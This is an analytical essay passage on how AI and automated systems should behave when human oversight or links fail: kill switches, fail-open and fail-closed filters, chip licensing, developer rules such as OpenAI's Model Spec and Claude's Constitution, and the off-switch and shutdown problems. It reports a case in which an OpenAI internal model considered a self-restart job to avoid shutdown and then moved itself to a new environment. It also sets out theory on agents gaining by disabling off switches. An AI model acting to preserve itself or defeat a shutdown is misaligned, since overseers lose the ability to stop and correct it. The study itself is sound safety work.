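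Designers can also vary how much of an organisation's AI they stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. An operator can therefore stop one suspicious refund without interrupting the company's other agents. The switch works by blocking the passwords and keys that the agent needs.

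*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes three classes of response for much larger emergencies. The mildest affects at most a single facility. The next includes shutting down groups of data centres or cutting parts of the network, and the most severe shuts down critical infrastructure such as electricity. The method also depends on the cause. If AI systems are interacting too fast for people to follow but none is working against people, automatic circuit breakers can separate the systems and reset quickly, much as stock exchanges pause trading during a crash. If an AI system resisted control, authorities would escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

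### Many systems stopping at once

The formula treats each machine as if it stopped alone. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 machines has ten false stops an hour, and a crew restarts the stopped machines one at a time, taking three minutes for each. If the stops happen at random times, a stopped machine is back at work after four or five minutes on average. If instead all 1,000 machines stop together once every 100 hours, the average rate of false stops is the same, but the average wait is 25 hours.

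If the cost of a false stop is proportional to the wait, Cs rises more than 300-fold. For a machine whose Cc is 1,000 times the original Cs, the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 25%. In San Francisco, stalled robotaxis also got in one another's way, which the calculation leaves out.

Cc can also rise, because a thousand unsupervised machines running the same software may all make the same mistake, and together they may do more than a thousand times the damage of one machine. The designer therefore has to estimate both costs for the whole fleet.

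A default that protects one machine can cause a wider failure when many machines follow it at once. This happened in South Australia in September 2016, when a storm brought down transmission lines and caused several brief dips in voltage. Many of the state's wind turbines had a protective setting that reduced their output after a certain number of dips, and nine wind farms cut back within seconds. The link to the neighbouring state overloaded and disconnected, and all of South Australia lost power. The setting had protected each turbine as intended, but nobody had allowed for so many reacting together.

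One decision can shut off an AI service for all its users. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July. Finer access controls would have kept the models available to some users.

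Competing services can fail together too. The Business Index's *Why One Cloud Outage Could Take Down Every AI Company at Once* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down on the same day because they shared cloud infrastructure. A company that used one as a backup for another would have lost both.

Smaller disruptions have become common. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises an analysis by Ookla, a network-testing company, of problem reports from American users of four AI services. Ookla counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. There were 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. Part of the increase may come from growth, because a service with many new users gets more reports even if it is no less reliable. The reports can also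 concern login problems as well as complete outages.

Operators can stagger the stops, for instance by having the cars nearest to a parking space stop first. The remaining cars then drive unsupervised for longer, so this helps only where the extra minutes of driving are fairly safe.

### Dependence on AI as a cost of stopping

Stopping also becomes more disruptive as people come to rely on the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to switch off its AI but still find it hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. Staff who never do a job by hand gradually forget how, and the organisation may stop hiring people who know.

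Suppose continuing without oversight is at first 1,000 times as harmful as a false stop, and the harm from a false stop grows by half every year. The threshold rises from 0.1% to 1.1% by the sixth year, so the single alarm in the earlier example no longer justifies stopping. Each decision to continue is correct according to the formula, but the organisation has reached a point where it should ignore warnings it used to act on, and every further year without practice makes this worse.

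It is hard to say how far this has gone. In a survey by PagerDuty, which sells software for handling outages, 74% of executives said their company would struggle to function without AI (APMdigest, *75% of Companies Consider AI Essential to Operations*). Nearly three in four enterprises told the automation company Zapier that losing AI suppliers would disrupt their core operations (Flanigan, 2026, *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core*). Both companies benefit if customers worry about such disruptions.

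*Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found much less dependence. 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Executives who used AI themselves did so for only about an hour and a half a week. A firm that AI has not made more productive can presumably manage without it for a while. However, the survey dates from early 2026 at the latest, and companies have handed more work to agents since. An average across all firms is also weak evidence about the hospital or bank where a stop would do the most harm.

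None of these figures measures how many hours or days an institution could work without AI. Lagonsin (2026), in *European firms lack AI shutdown plans, survey finds*, reports on a survey of 681 specialists in Europe by the professional association ISACA. Asked how fast their employer could halt an AI system if a security incident occurred, 59% did not know, and only 21% said it would take half an hour or less. An organisation that has never tried to stop its AI probably does not know what losses a stop would cause either.

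Failures of ordinary computer systems give some idea of how people would cope if an AI controller shut down. In May 2021, criminals attacked Ireland's public health service with ransomware, and the service switched off all its IT systems to limit the damage. Hospitals kept treating emergencies using paper records but cancelled many appointments. Restoring nearly all the servers and applications took about four months. The hospitals could therefore provide a minimum service for a long time, though with severe disruption. Many of their staff had worked with paper before, and people who have only ever worked with AI may find it harder to manage without it.

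The harm from a stop also depends on how long it lasts. A bank may be able to check payments by hand for two hours but not for two days. British regulators already require financial firms to set an "impact tolerance", the longest or most extensive disruption that is tolerable for each important service, and to show that they can stay within it. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that firms often check whether an AI system is accurate and fair but leave it out of this planning. Many firms also depend on the same few model suppliers, and an individual firm cannot see or change this shared dependence. If a firm included its AI in the planning, the designer could use the tolerance to work out how long the system can stay stopped before somebody has to restore at least part of the service.

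McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a legally required shutdown could disrupt work around the world and advises organisations to have a plan. Perez would go further by requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption, such as sorting patients by urgency, authorising payments or supplying water. None of the existing laws Perez examined imposes this duty.

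Staff need to practice the plan, for example by working without AI for a day. Managers can choose a quiet day and switch the system back on if something goes wrong, so the drill costs less than a real stop. It also lets them measure Cs and keeps it from growing. A false stop provides some of the same practice, so its true cost may be slightly lower than the value of the lost work.

The backup must not depend on the system it replaces. In the PagerDuty survey, 81% of executives trusted AI agents to act for the company during a crisis such as a service outage. If those agents run on the service that has failed, the company can't manage the crisis unless people can still do it themselves.

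### Costs that nobody can estimate

The formula requires a figure for Cc, which may not exist for the worst outcomes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) tries to price published scenarios. In one, AI systems take control of power plants and cause blackouts. The playbook assumes that 5 to 15% of electricity demand in the European Union and the United States goes unmet for three months, at a cost of $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour. The two regions use roughly 1.65 billion megawatt-hours in that time, so the implied loss is between $0.8 trillion and $3.7 trillion. The range is wide even for this one scenario, and the calculation does not include how likely the scenario is.

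Very large values of Cc lead to strange results. In the earlier example, even when the single alarm stays silent for a period, there is a one-in-a-million chance that oversight has been lost. If continuing after a loss is a trillion times as bad as a false stop, that chance is far above the threshold, and the system should never run. A designer could justify almost any rule by choosing how bad to assume the catastrophe would be.

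Some philosophers would set the probabilities aside in such cases. Hans Jonas argued in 1979 that when the stakes are high enough, people should give a prediction of doom more weight than a prediction of bliss. A more exact version is the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Stephen Gardiner defended it in 2006, but only for cases where people have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option offers, and would risk disaster by choosing any other option.

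For many AI agents, a precautionary stop fits these conditions well. If the worst result of stopping is a late batch of translations, the company can accept that even when the danger is very unlikely. A stopped system can also start again when its overseers return, whereas some harms are permanent. Gruetzemacher applies this caution to circuit breakers too, arguing that a compromised breaker should disconnect the AI system by default. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that authorities may need the ability to shut down a data centre quickly if it is running an AI system that has escaped control. It mentions switching off parts of the electricity grid as a last resort that needs more research.

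The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised the main objection to precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). If precaution means avoiding every action that might cause serious harm, it gives no guidance, because doing nothing might cause serious harm too. For example, stopping an AI that balances a power grid could cut off hospitals, so stopping and continuing both have a disastrous worst case. Maximin, which picks the option with the least bad worst case, can then favour continuing, or the choice can depend on details that nobody knows.

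Gruetzemacher accepts this for the most severe class of response. A widespread shutdown of power and production would probably affect billions of people through the loss of medicine, food and water, so an automatic trigger is generally unsuitable. Even a trigger that gave a false alarm once in 1,000 years on average would have about a 5% chance of giving one within 50 years. The decision to shut down should instead require very strong evidence and the highest political authority.

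The proposal makes one exception. If a loss of control made the people in charge of the infrastructure unreachable, standing instructions might have to make shutdown the default when no other orders arrive. The Soviet Perimeter system similarly used silence from the leadership as part of its trigger, and both carry the risk that the silence has an ordinary cause.

The two sides disagree mostly about stops that are themselves dangerous, so making those stops less dangerous would settle part of the dispute. Gruetzemacher recommends investing in backup power and supplies of food and medicine, partly because leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable. The formula supports this investment, because when Cs is small compared with Cc, halving Cs halves the probability of loss at which stopping becomes worthwhile. This is true whatever the value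 of Cc, so an institution can lower that threshold without first agreeing on how bad a catastrophe would be.

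## When someone cuts the link on purpose

The calculations for choosing a default assume that oversight fails at a fixed rate. With an attacker, that rate depends on the default, because people cut a link more often when they gain from what the system does next.

Suppose a company's delivery robots lose contact ten times a year through ordinary faults. Stopping costs the company $100 each time, and continuing unsupervised costs $300 on average, so stopping is the better rule, at $1,000 a year instead of $3,000. Then a rival discovers that jamming a robot's radio costs $20 and brings in $50 of extra business whenever the robot stops. If the rival does this every day, the company has 375 stops a year and loses $37,500. Letting the robots continue would remove the rival's motive, but it would help a thief who has tricked a robot into a false delivery and jams its radio so that nobody can correct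 it.

An attacker can also choose when the link fails. If a security robot's link is down for one hour in 1,000 and somebody tries to break in during one hour in 10,000, the two coincide by chance about once in 1,100 years. A burglar with a jammer can cut the link during every break-in.

### Access only by permission

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight design principles for protecting information in computers. Under one of them, "fail-safe defaults", a system grants access only when a rule permits it, rather than allowing everything except what a rule forbids.

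They preferred permission because it makes mistakes easier to notice. If a programmer leaves out a rule in a system based on permissions, which a locksmith would call fail-secure, a legitimate user cannot open a file and soon complains. The same mistake in a system based on prohibitions lets somebody open a file that should be closed to them, and normal work may never reveal it.

The principle implies that an AI agent should not treat silence from its overseers as permission for anything new, but it does not settle whether a moving machine should stop. Saltzer and Schroeder also counted denial of use as a security violation, and their examples included crashing a system and firing a bullet into a computer. A system that refuses everything when its link fails protects its data, but it also lets an attacker put it out of service by cutting the link.

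They also warned against confusing protection from mistakes with protection from attack. Careful design can make it very unlikely that someone bypasses a mechanism by accident, but it does little to stop someone who tries to bypass it deliberately. A simple heartbeat has the same limitation, because an attacker may be able to imitate it.

### Filters that do not answer

Many AI services use a second model to check requests and answers for harmful content. If this filter crashes or takes too long, the service has to either let the request through (fail-open) or hold it back (fail-closed).

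Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a fail-open rule for its Azure OpenAI service. If the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request completes unfiltered. The response carries the usual success code, and only an error message inside it shows that it wasn't filtered. Microsoft advises developers to check for this message. They can in effect make the service fail-closed by discarding every response that contains it, but may not know they have this option if they haven't read that part of the documentation.

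According to the internet company Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, customers can set each category of content, such as hate or self-harm, to "block" or "flag". If the filter does not respond and at least one category is set to "block", the gateway stops the request. If the customer only wanted the request flagged, it goes ahead unchecked, which Cloudflare justifies as giving priority to availability. This division is sensible because a customer who only wants a record of doubtful requests has already decided to let them through.

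Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and its filter is unavailable 0.1% of the time. About 10,000 requests a day then arrive while the filter is down. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a fail-open service lets through ten harmful requests a day, while a fail-closed one turns away 9,990 harmless ones. Many companies would accept the ten harmful requests, but that estimate assumes harmful requests arrive at random times. It could be far too low if someone can cause an outage or wait for one.

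Coding agents can do more damage than chatbots, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fails closed. When its automated checker cannot reach a verdict, the program reports that it "could not evaluate this action and is blocking it for safety". This can happen for ordinary reasons, such as an Amazon cloud account that lacks access to the checker's model.

Such a rule is bearable because an agent can do most of its work while its checker is down. Anthropic explains that the agent can read and search files without a check, and can also edit files in the project folder, where the user can review and undo the changes. Shell commands, web access and changes elsewhere need approval.

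The checker also blocks some harmless actions when it is working. In Anthropic's test, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real ones. If every block ended the session, about 13% of sessions with 500 harmless checked actions would finish. Instead, the agent gets the refusal as a message and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, the program stops the agent and asks the user. If there is no user interface, and so nobody to ask, the program ends the process.

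OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar arrangement for the company's coding agent, Codex, but distinguishes a refusal from a missing answer. After a refusal, the agent must find a substantially safer alternative or ask the user. After a timeout, the program notifies the agent that the delay alone does not prove the action unsafe. The action presumably stays blocked because it still lacks approval, but the agent has no reason to abandon it permanently. The distinction is useful because a timeout, unlike a refusal, is evidence about the reviewer or the connection rather than the action.

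### Guidance for industrial control

Shutting down a water plant can do more harm than the faulty AI component that caused the shutdown. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies, recommends keeping the process running without the AI.

Under the guidance, operators should be able to return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. They should set thresholds for switching, such as minimum performance or safety, and their emergency plans should include ways to bypass or replace the AI. The guidance also suggests asking suppliers whether a product can work without continuous internet access. A plant whose AI runs in a distant data centre could lose the AI whenever someone cuts the connection.

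CISA also wants to limit what an attacker could reach through the AI. Where possible, the plant should send data out to the AI system without giving that system permanent access to the plant. The agencies recommend limiting active control by AI when no human is in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

The conventional controller has the same role here as the backup controller in a Simplex design. It needs at least as much protection as the AI, because an attacker who can trigger the switch can decide which of the two runs the plant. The guidance also lists the loss of manual skills among the risks of relying on AI. It leaves the thresholds to each operator, so two plants could follow it and still behave quite differently in the same attack.

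### Jamming in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links between drones and their operators, as well as the satellite signals drones use to navigate. A drone that returned home whenever it lost contact, as many civilian drones do, would be easy to defeat.

Reports from 2026 describe drone makers on both sides reducing their dependence on these signals. In June, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported that people still flew the drones by hand, but that neural networks could recognise objects and steer the last stretch to the target. In August, an analyst from Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment described drones that could finish a mission after jamming had cut off their operators (24 Канал, *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, 2026). In October, LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("It is already impossible to stop the development",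 2026) reported growing use of AI-guided drones and explained why jamming might be losing its effect.

Russia has responded to Ukrainian jamming in a similar way. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, describes attack drones that navigate by stored images of the terrain, so they depend less on satellite signals.

These functions leave very different decisions to the machine. Navigating by images replaces a satellite signal and does not involve choosing whom to attack. A drone that steers itself over the last stretch to its target may be carrying out an operator's choice. The original US directive on autonomous weapons also allowed this after a lost link. Choosing a target without an operator leaves the decision of whom to attack to the machine.

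This appears to have happened in Kyiv on 2 December 2026. NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reports an account by Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president. One jamming system stopped drones from using satellite navigation to attack targets, and another disrupted the radio links of drones that operators controlled directly. A Shahed drone that loses remote guidance normally searches for a target until it runs out of fuel. This time, Beskrestnov said, the drones followed a different procedure and relied on their own guidance, so they struck essentially "anywhere". The attack killed nine people, injured 47 and damaged sites including four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German Embassy.

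UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* gives the same explanation, but its source is the same adviser, who cited the pattern of the strikes as evidence. If he is right, the jamming took away Russia's control over where the drones struck without stopping them, and may have put people who lived far from any likely target in more danger.

A simple calculation shows why a weapon maker would want this kind of fallback. Let h be the probability that a drone hits its target with an operator's help, a the probability that it does so alone, and j the probability that jamming cuts the link. The hit rates are

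- without a fallback: (1 − j)h;
- with a fallback: (1 − j)h + ja.

The second is higher whenever j and a are above zero. With invented values of h = 60%, a = 30% and j = 70%, the fallback raises the hit rate from 18% to 39%. If the enemy jams 90% of the links, the rate rises from 6% to 33%. The fallback therefore becomes more valuable as jamming increases. A maker who counts only hits would have no reason to reject it except its price. The formula leaves out harm to people whom nobody meant to attack, most of whom, in a war, live on the other side.

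One response to jamming is full autonomy, which Valle calls possibly feasible but hardly desirable for the military. Another is to protect the link. In Ukraine, both armies have flown small drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect. The cable limits the drones' range, but the operator stays in control throughout the flight.

Civilian companies face a weaker version of the same pressure. Customers may leave a service that stops more often than its competitors, and Cloudflare cites availability as its reason for letting flagged requests through. But few civilian systems face an enemy who attacks their links every day, and courts and regulators can make companies pay for harm to bystanders. The experience in Ukraine is therefore good evidence of the direction of competitive pressure, but not of its strength elsewhere.

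### Leaving the attacker less to gain

Designers cannot always keep a link open, but they can limit what an attacker gains by cutting it. They first have to prevent forged heartbeats. Otherwise, an attacker could cut off the overseers and send the machine false signals that all is well.

In one common method, the machine and the overseer's computer share a secret key. The machine sends a new random number each time, and the overseer's computer replies with a code calculated from the number and the key. The machine does the same calculation and compares the results. A recording of an earlier reply fails because the number has changed, and a random guess at a 128-bit code succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. The attacker can still block the messages, and the effect of that depends on what the machine does by default when valid replies stop.

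Separate channels make blocking harder, but an attacker will look for anything they share, such as an antenna, a power supply or an administrator's account. A radio link and a cable are therefore a better pair than two radio links. Reserving one channel for heartbeats and stop commands also helps, because that channel carries little data and engineers can keep it simple.

The default can also differ from one action to another, much as a fire exit can open freely from the inside and stay locked from the outside. For a driverless vehicle it might look like this:

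| Action | Default when authenticated heartbeats stop | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Steer, balance and brake for obstacles | Continue | Stopping these functions could cause a crash within seconds |
| Drive to a suitable stopping place | Continue for a limited time | The current lane may be dangerous |
| Accept a new destination | Refuse | The order may come from whoever cut the link |
| Change software, keys or safety limits | Refuse until an authorised person confirms through a second channel | The effects would outlast the interruption |

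The vehicle is then fail-operational in its movements and fail-secure in the orders it accepts. The delivery company could likewise let its robots finish a delivery already under way, within a time limit, before they park with the remaining parcels locked inside. The rival would then win fewer customers by jamming them. If the gain fell below the $20 each attempt costs, the rival would have no financial reason to continue.

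Keeping a robot's default secret offers little protection, because an attacker can learn it by cutting the link once and watching what the robot does. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers not to rely on attackers' ignorance of how a mechanism works.

### Chips that need a licence to run

Some researchers have proposed applying the permission principle to the chips that run AI models. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a design called offline licensing:

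1. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware, the basic software that controls it, is genuine.
2. The chip's owner obtains a licence, a digitally signed message that states how much work that chip may do.
3. The chip counts its work, for instance in clock cycles.
4. If the count exceeds the allowance, the chip halts until the owner supplies a new licence.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which a chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity when its licence expires. The licence is like a lease that runs out after a set amount of work instead of at a set time. A chip that performs 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up an allowance of 4 × 10¹⁵ cycles in about a month of continuous operation. The chip needs no connection between renewals, so a brief network outage has no effect.

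The licences are mainly meant to make chips less useful to people who should not have them. A thief, or a buyer who received a chip in breach of export controls, could use it only until its licence ran out. Governments or companies could also use licences to prevent unapproved use more generally. But the 2024 design only switches chips on or off, so a licensed owner could still use them to train or run a dangerous model. If the authorities could no longer see what a data centre was doing, they could refuse to renew its licences, but the chips would keep working until the current licences expired.

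The length of the licence therefore involves a trade-off. Suppose chips run continuously and each owner gets a full new licence as soon as half of the old one is left:

| Licence lasts | Average use a thief gets from a stolen chip | Longest licensing outage that stops no honest owner's chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1.5 days | 1 day |
| 30 days | 22.5 days | 15 days |
| 180 days | 135 days | 90 days |

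The reserve that protects an honest owner from an outage also helps a thief. Expiry at least gives more warning than a jammed radio. A hospital or data centre that knows its licence will run out in ten days has time to move essential work elsewhere and shut the rest down properly.

Critics can object that licensing creates a single point of failure. If the provider's computers break down for long enough, or an attacker disables them, chips stop everywhere. Licensing also concentrates power, because whoever issues the licences could threaten to switch off a competitor's data centres or another country's hospitals. In June 2026, one US government order made a company withdraw two AI models from all their users. A licensing authority could have similar power over every model that runs on its chips.

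Supporters can reply that several institutions could share this power. Suppose five of them in different countries each hold a key, and a chip accepts any licence that three have signed. No institution could then block a licence alone, and a thief with one stolen key could not issue one. If each institution is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others, fewer than three are available only about 0.001% of the time. Longer licences would help owners through an outage, and letting chips run at reduced capacity after a licence expires could keep essential services running.

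Sharing the keys addresses the technical part of the objection better than the political part. Five institutions under allied governments might refuse a licence together, and an owner in a rival country would have little reason to trust any of them. The 2024 proposal is also meant to cover chips already in use, if a firmware update can add the licence check to them. A manufacturer that can add the check this way could presumably change its rules later, so one company would still control how the chips respond to a licence even if five institutions shared the power to issue it.

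## Whether a learned system will carry out its default

Engineers can write a vehicle's rules for lost heartbeats into ordinary code, which runs the same way each time. For a language model, developers usually describe the default in words, train the model on that description and perhaps repeat it in the prompt. Following the default is then a learned behaviour, as uncertain in unfamiliar conditions as anything else the model has learned.

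### What developers ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has a default that suits agents whose users stop responding. Before a long task, the agent and its user agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers the goals the agent may pursue, the money, time and data it may use, and the points at which it must ask. Every scope "must include a shutdown timer", and when the time is up, the agent stops acting until someone confirms a new scope.

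A system with a timer doesn't need to detect the loss of oversight, because the timer runs out whether or not anyone is watching. But the timer can be slow to stop the system. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent offers to book a business trip to London within 24 hours. If the traveller becomes unreachable after an hour, the agent may keep booking for another 23 hours.

Language models also have no built-in clock. OpenAI suggests recording each scope in a structured form, with fields such as the permitted tools, a deadline and a maximum cost, so that the platform can enforce it. Ordinary software can then run the timer, which would otherwise depend on the model checking the time.

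The agent must hold its sub-agents to the same limits it works under, including any request to stop. If an agent starts five sub-agents and each starts five more, a stop order has to reach 30 sub-agents, and it may not reach any if the top agent stops before passing it on. An expiry time is more robust because the agent can send it with the work and doesn't have to send anything later.

OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), compares the new version with the one from August 2026 in detail but does not mention the timer, so it is unclear whether the requirement survives. The report describes a new "root"-level rule, which no instruction in a conversation can override. It requires the model to remain corrigible, meaning open to correction. The model must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace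 or stop it, and must not evade monitoring or withhold relevant information. It must not place its own judgement above their legitimate decisions, even when it is confident.

The 2025 version had already banned self-preservation and evading shutdown as goals in themselves, but it let a model consider them strictly as a means of following its instructions. An agent told to finish an experiment by Friday might conclude that staying switched on was part of the task. An explicit duty to accept a stop makes that conclusion harder to justify.

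Under the revision, the model should also flag evidence of compromised oversight, a change Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. According to 日本時事新聞, the model should do so through legitimate channels where they exist. The model needs a further rule for cases where every channel has failed.

*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) sets a default for Anthropic's Claude models when oversight is lost. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has compromised the chain of people entitled to direct it, for instance by stealing its weights or attempting unauthorised training, it should withdraw its help and become "safely passive and non-participatory". The same applies if Anthropic's official processes involve extreme misconduct. Even then, Claude should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown, because Anthropic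 does not want Claude's opinion of its overseers to justify such acts.

The constitution allows a milder response when overseers have merely gone home. If Claude notices that no human is aware a process is still running, it may bring the work to an orderly close, or at least seek human attention before continuing.

| Rule | Trigger | Action | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's timer (2025) | The agreed time runs out | Stop until someone confirms a new scope | None, even if continuing seems to be in the user's interest |
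| OpenAI's corrigibility rule (2026) | An authorised person orders a pause or stop | Comply, and raise any objection through legitimate channels | Covers authorised people and legitimate decisions only |
| Anthropic's rule on compromised authority (2026) | Strong evidence of theft, unauthorised training or extreme misconduct | Withdraw help and become passive | Still no deception, sabotage, escape or resistance to shutdown |

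An agent can follow rules like these and still make its overseers uneasy. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model working as a research assistant had read in a Slack conversation that a system update would shut down its instance. According to IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), the model considered setting up an external job to restart itself but decided against it. Instead, it saved handover notes, warned the researchers about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it changed its own configuration and moved itself to the new environment.

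The move is harder to classify than handover notes, which are good practice, or a hidden restart job, which would have defeated the shutdown, because the researchers supplied the key but the model arranged for itself to continue. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not count the behaviour as misalignment, but said that a model that prepares for its shutdown could make other incidents worse.

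### The off-switch game

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley asked when a machine would have a reason of its own to let people switch it off. In their off-switch game, a machine wants what a human wants but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, and the machine knows only the probabilities. It has three options:

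- act at once, which is worth E[U], the average value of U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- defer, by proposing the action and leaving the off switch to the human.

An informed human allows the action only if U is positive, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than the value of acting or switching off, because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the human blocks the action when it would be worth −20.

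Without the human, the machine can only compare the expected value of acting, −2, with that of switching off, 0, so it switches itself off. This result depends on the odds. If the chance of a good outcome is 0.9 and the chance of a bad one is 0.1, acting is worth 9 − 2 = 7 and the machine continues. With these payoffs, it continues whenever it estimates the chance of a good outcome at more than two-thirds. The model therefore gives no general reason to stop when oversight disappears.

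It does give the machine a reason to wait if the human will probably return. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, deferring is worth 9 and acting is worth 7. If the human returns with probability q and the delay reduces the expected value by c, waiting is worth 9q − c, which is better than acting only if 9q − c > 7. If the human is certain to return, the machine should wait as long as c is less than 2. If the delay loses nothing, it should act once the chance of a return falls below 78%. Such a machine would therefore pause during a short outage but might start acting again during a long one.

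Human mistakes weaken the case for deferring as well. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, a bad action sometimes goes ahead and a good one sometimes doesn't:

| Machine's probability that the action is good | Act | Switch off | Defer to a perfect human | Human error rate above which deferring is no longer best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 18% |
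| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 2% |

The more certain the machine is, the less it gains from supervision and the fewer human mistakes it should tolerate, provided its certainty is justified. Suppose an action gains 10 if it is right and loses 20 if it is wrong, and training has left the machine 90% confident when the true chance of being right is 60%. The machine expects to gain 7 by acting but loses 2 on average. If it defers to an informed human who blocks the wrong actions, it gains 6 on average. The human is valuable here because the machine's estimate is wrong, but the machine cannot account for an error it doesn't know about. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a machine with a sufficiently mistaken model of human values may lose its reason to defer even while the human is present.

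### When the machine sees more than the human

In the original off-switch game, the human has all the relevant facts. In 2024, Andrew Garber and colleagues studied a partially observable version, in which each side knows things the other doesn't. They found that the machine should sometimes act without asking, even when it shares the human's goals and the human is perfectly rational.

In a hypothetical example, an agent is about to delete a folder to free up space. Deleting it is worth −20 if someone still needs the files and there is no backup, and +10 otherwise. The agent can see whether there is a backup, and the human knows whether anyone needs the files. There is a 50% chance of a backup and a 50% chance that someone needs the files.

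If the agent always asks before deleting the folder, a human who needs the files refuses, because agreeing has an even chance of yielding +10 or −20. A human who doesn't need them agrees. The average result is 5. If the agent instead deletes the folder without asking when it sees a backup, and asks only when it doesn't, the average rises to 7.5. The human then knows that a request means there is no backup, and always decides correctly.

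The agent could also have asked every time and mentioned the backup, which would give 7.5 without bypassing anyone. Better communication can help the two sides get what they want and never hurts, but Garber and colleagues found that it need not lead to more deference. In some games, a limited channel makes the machine defer less in the best joint strategy. They also found that always deferring remains among the best strategies if the machine has no private information.

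Under this theory, the machine has the least reason to defer to a human who can still press the switch but no longer knows what the machine is doing. An example is a programmer who approves code changes without understanding them. A designer who wants the machine to ask anyway has to require it to, and accept that this will sometimes mean losing useful work.

### Machines that do not mind interruption

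A second line of research aims to build machines that neither seek nor avoid human interruption. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this in 2016 for systems that learn from rewards. For example, a robot might earn a reward of 6 for sorting boxes indoors and 10 for carrying boxes outside, but on half of its trips outside it rains and a person orders it back in with no reward.

Some learning methods, such as the widely used Sarsa, calculate the trip's value from what actually happened afterwards. This gives an average of 5, so the robot learns to stay indoors to avoid the interruptions. Q-learning instead uses the value of the best action available outside, which was carrying boxes, so the trip keeps its value of 10 however often someone calls the robot back.

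Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if it ends up behaving as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning and a modified form of Sarsa have this property, provided that interruptions leave the learner enough opportunity to explore. Their result concerns how interruptions affect what a system learns. It assumes that the interruption works, and does not show that a system able to plan ahead would not interfere with its off switch.

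It also doesn't help once human oversight is lost, because a machine that learns to act as though it won't be interrupted is designed to act the same way when no one is able to interrupt it.

In their 2015 paper on corrigibility, Nate Soares and colleagues considered machines that plan ahead. They wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the press, builds the same property into any helpers or successors, and otherwise does its job well. An ordinary goal-directed agent does not meet these requirements, because it can gain by preventing the press. If it values finishing the job at 10 and shutdown at 0, and sees a 50% chance of a press, it should give up as much as 5 to disable the button.

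One remedy is to compensate the agent so that shutdown is also worth 10. The agent then has no reason to block the button or press it, but it also has no reason to maintain it. If a storm damages the wire, the agent will not give up even 0.01 of value to repair it, and it may build helpers that have no button at all. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the designs they examined met all their requirements.

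### The shutdown problem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley showed in 2024 why it is hard to design agents that shut down reliably. He proved that agents meeting certain reasonable-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. More patient agents will give up more to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent earns one point a day and values each day's point 10% less than the previous day's. It would give up as much as 9 points today to avoid a shutdown tonight. If it values each day's point only 1% less, it would give up as much as 99.

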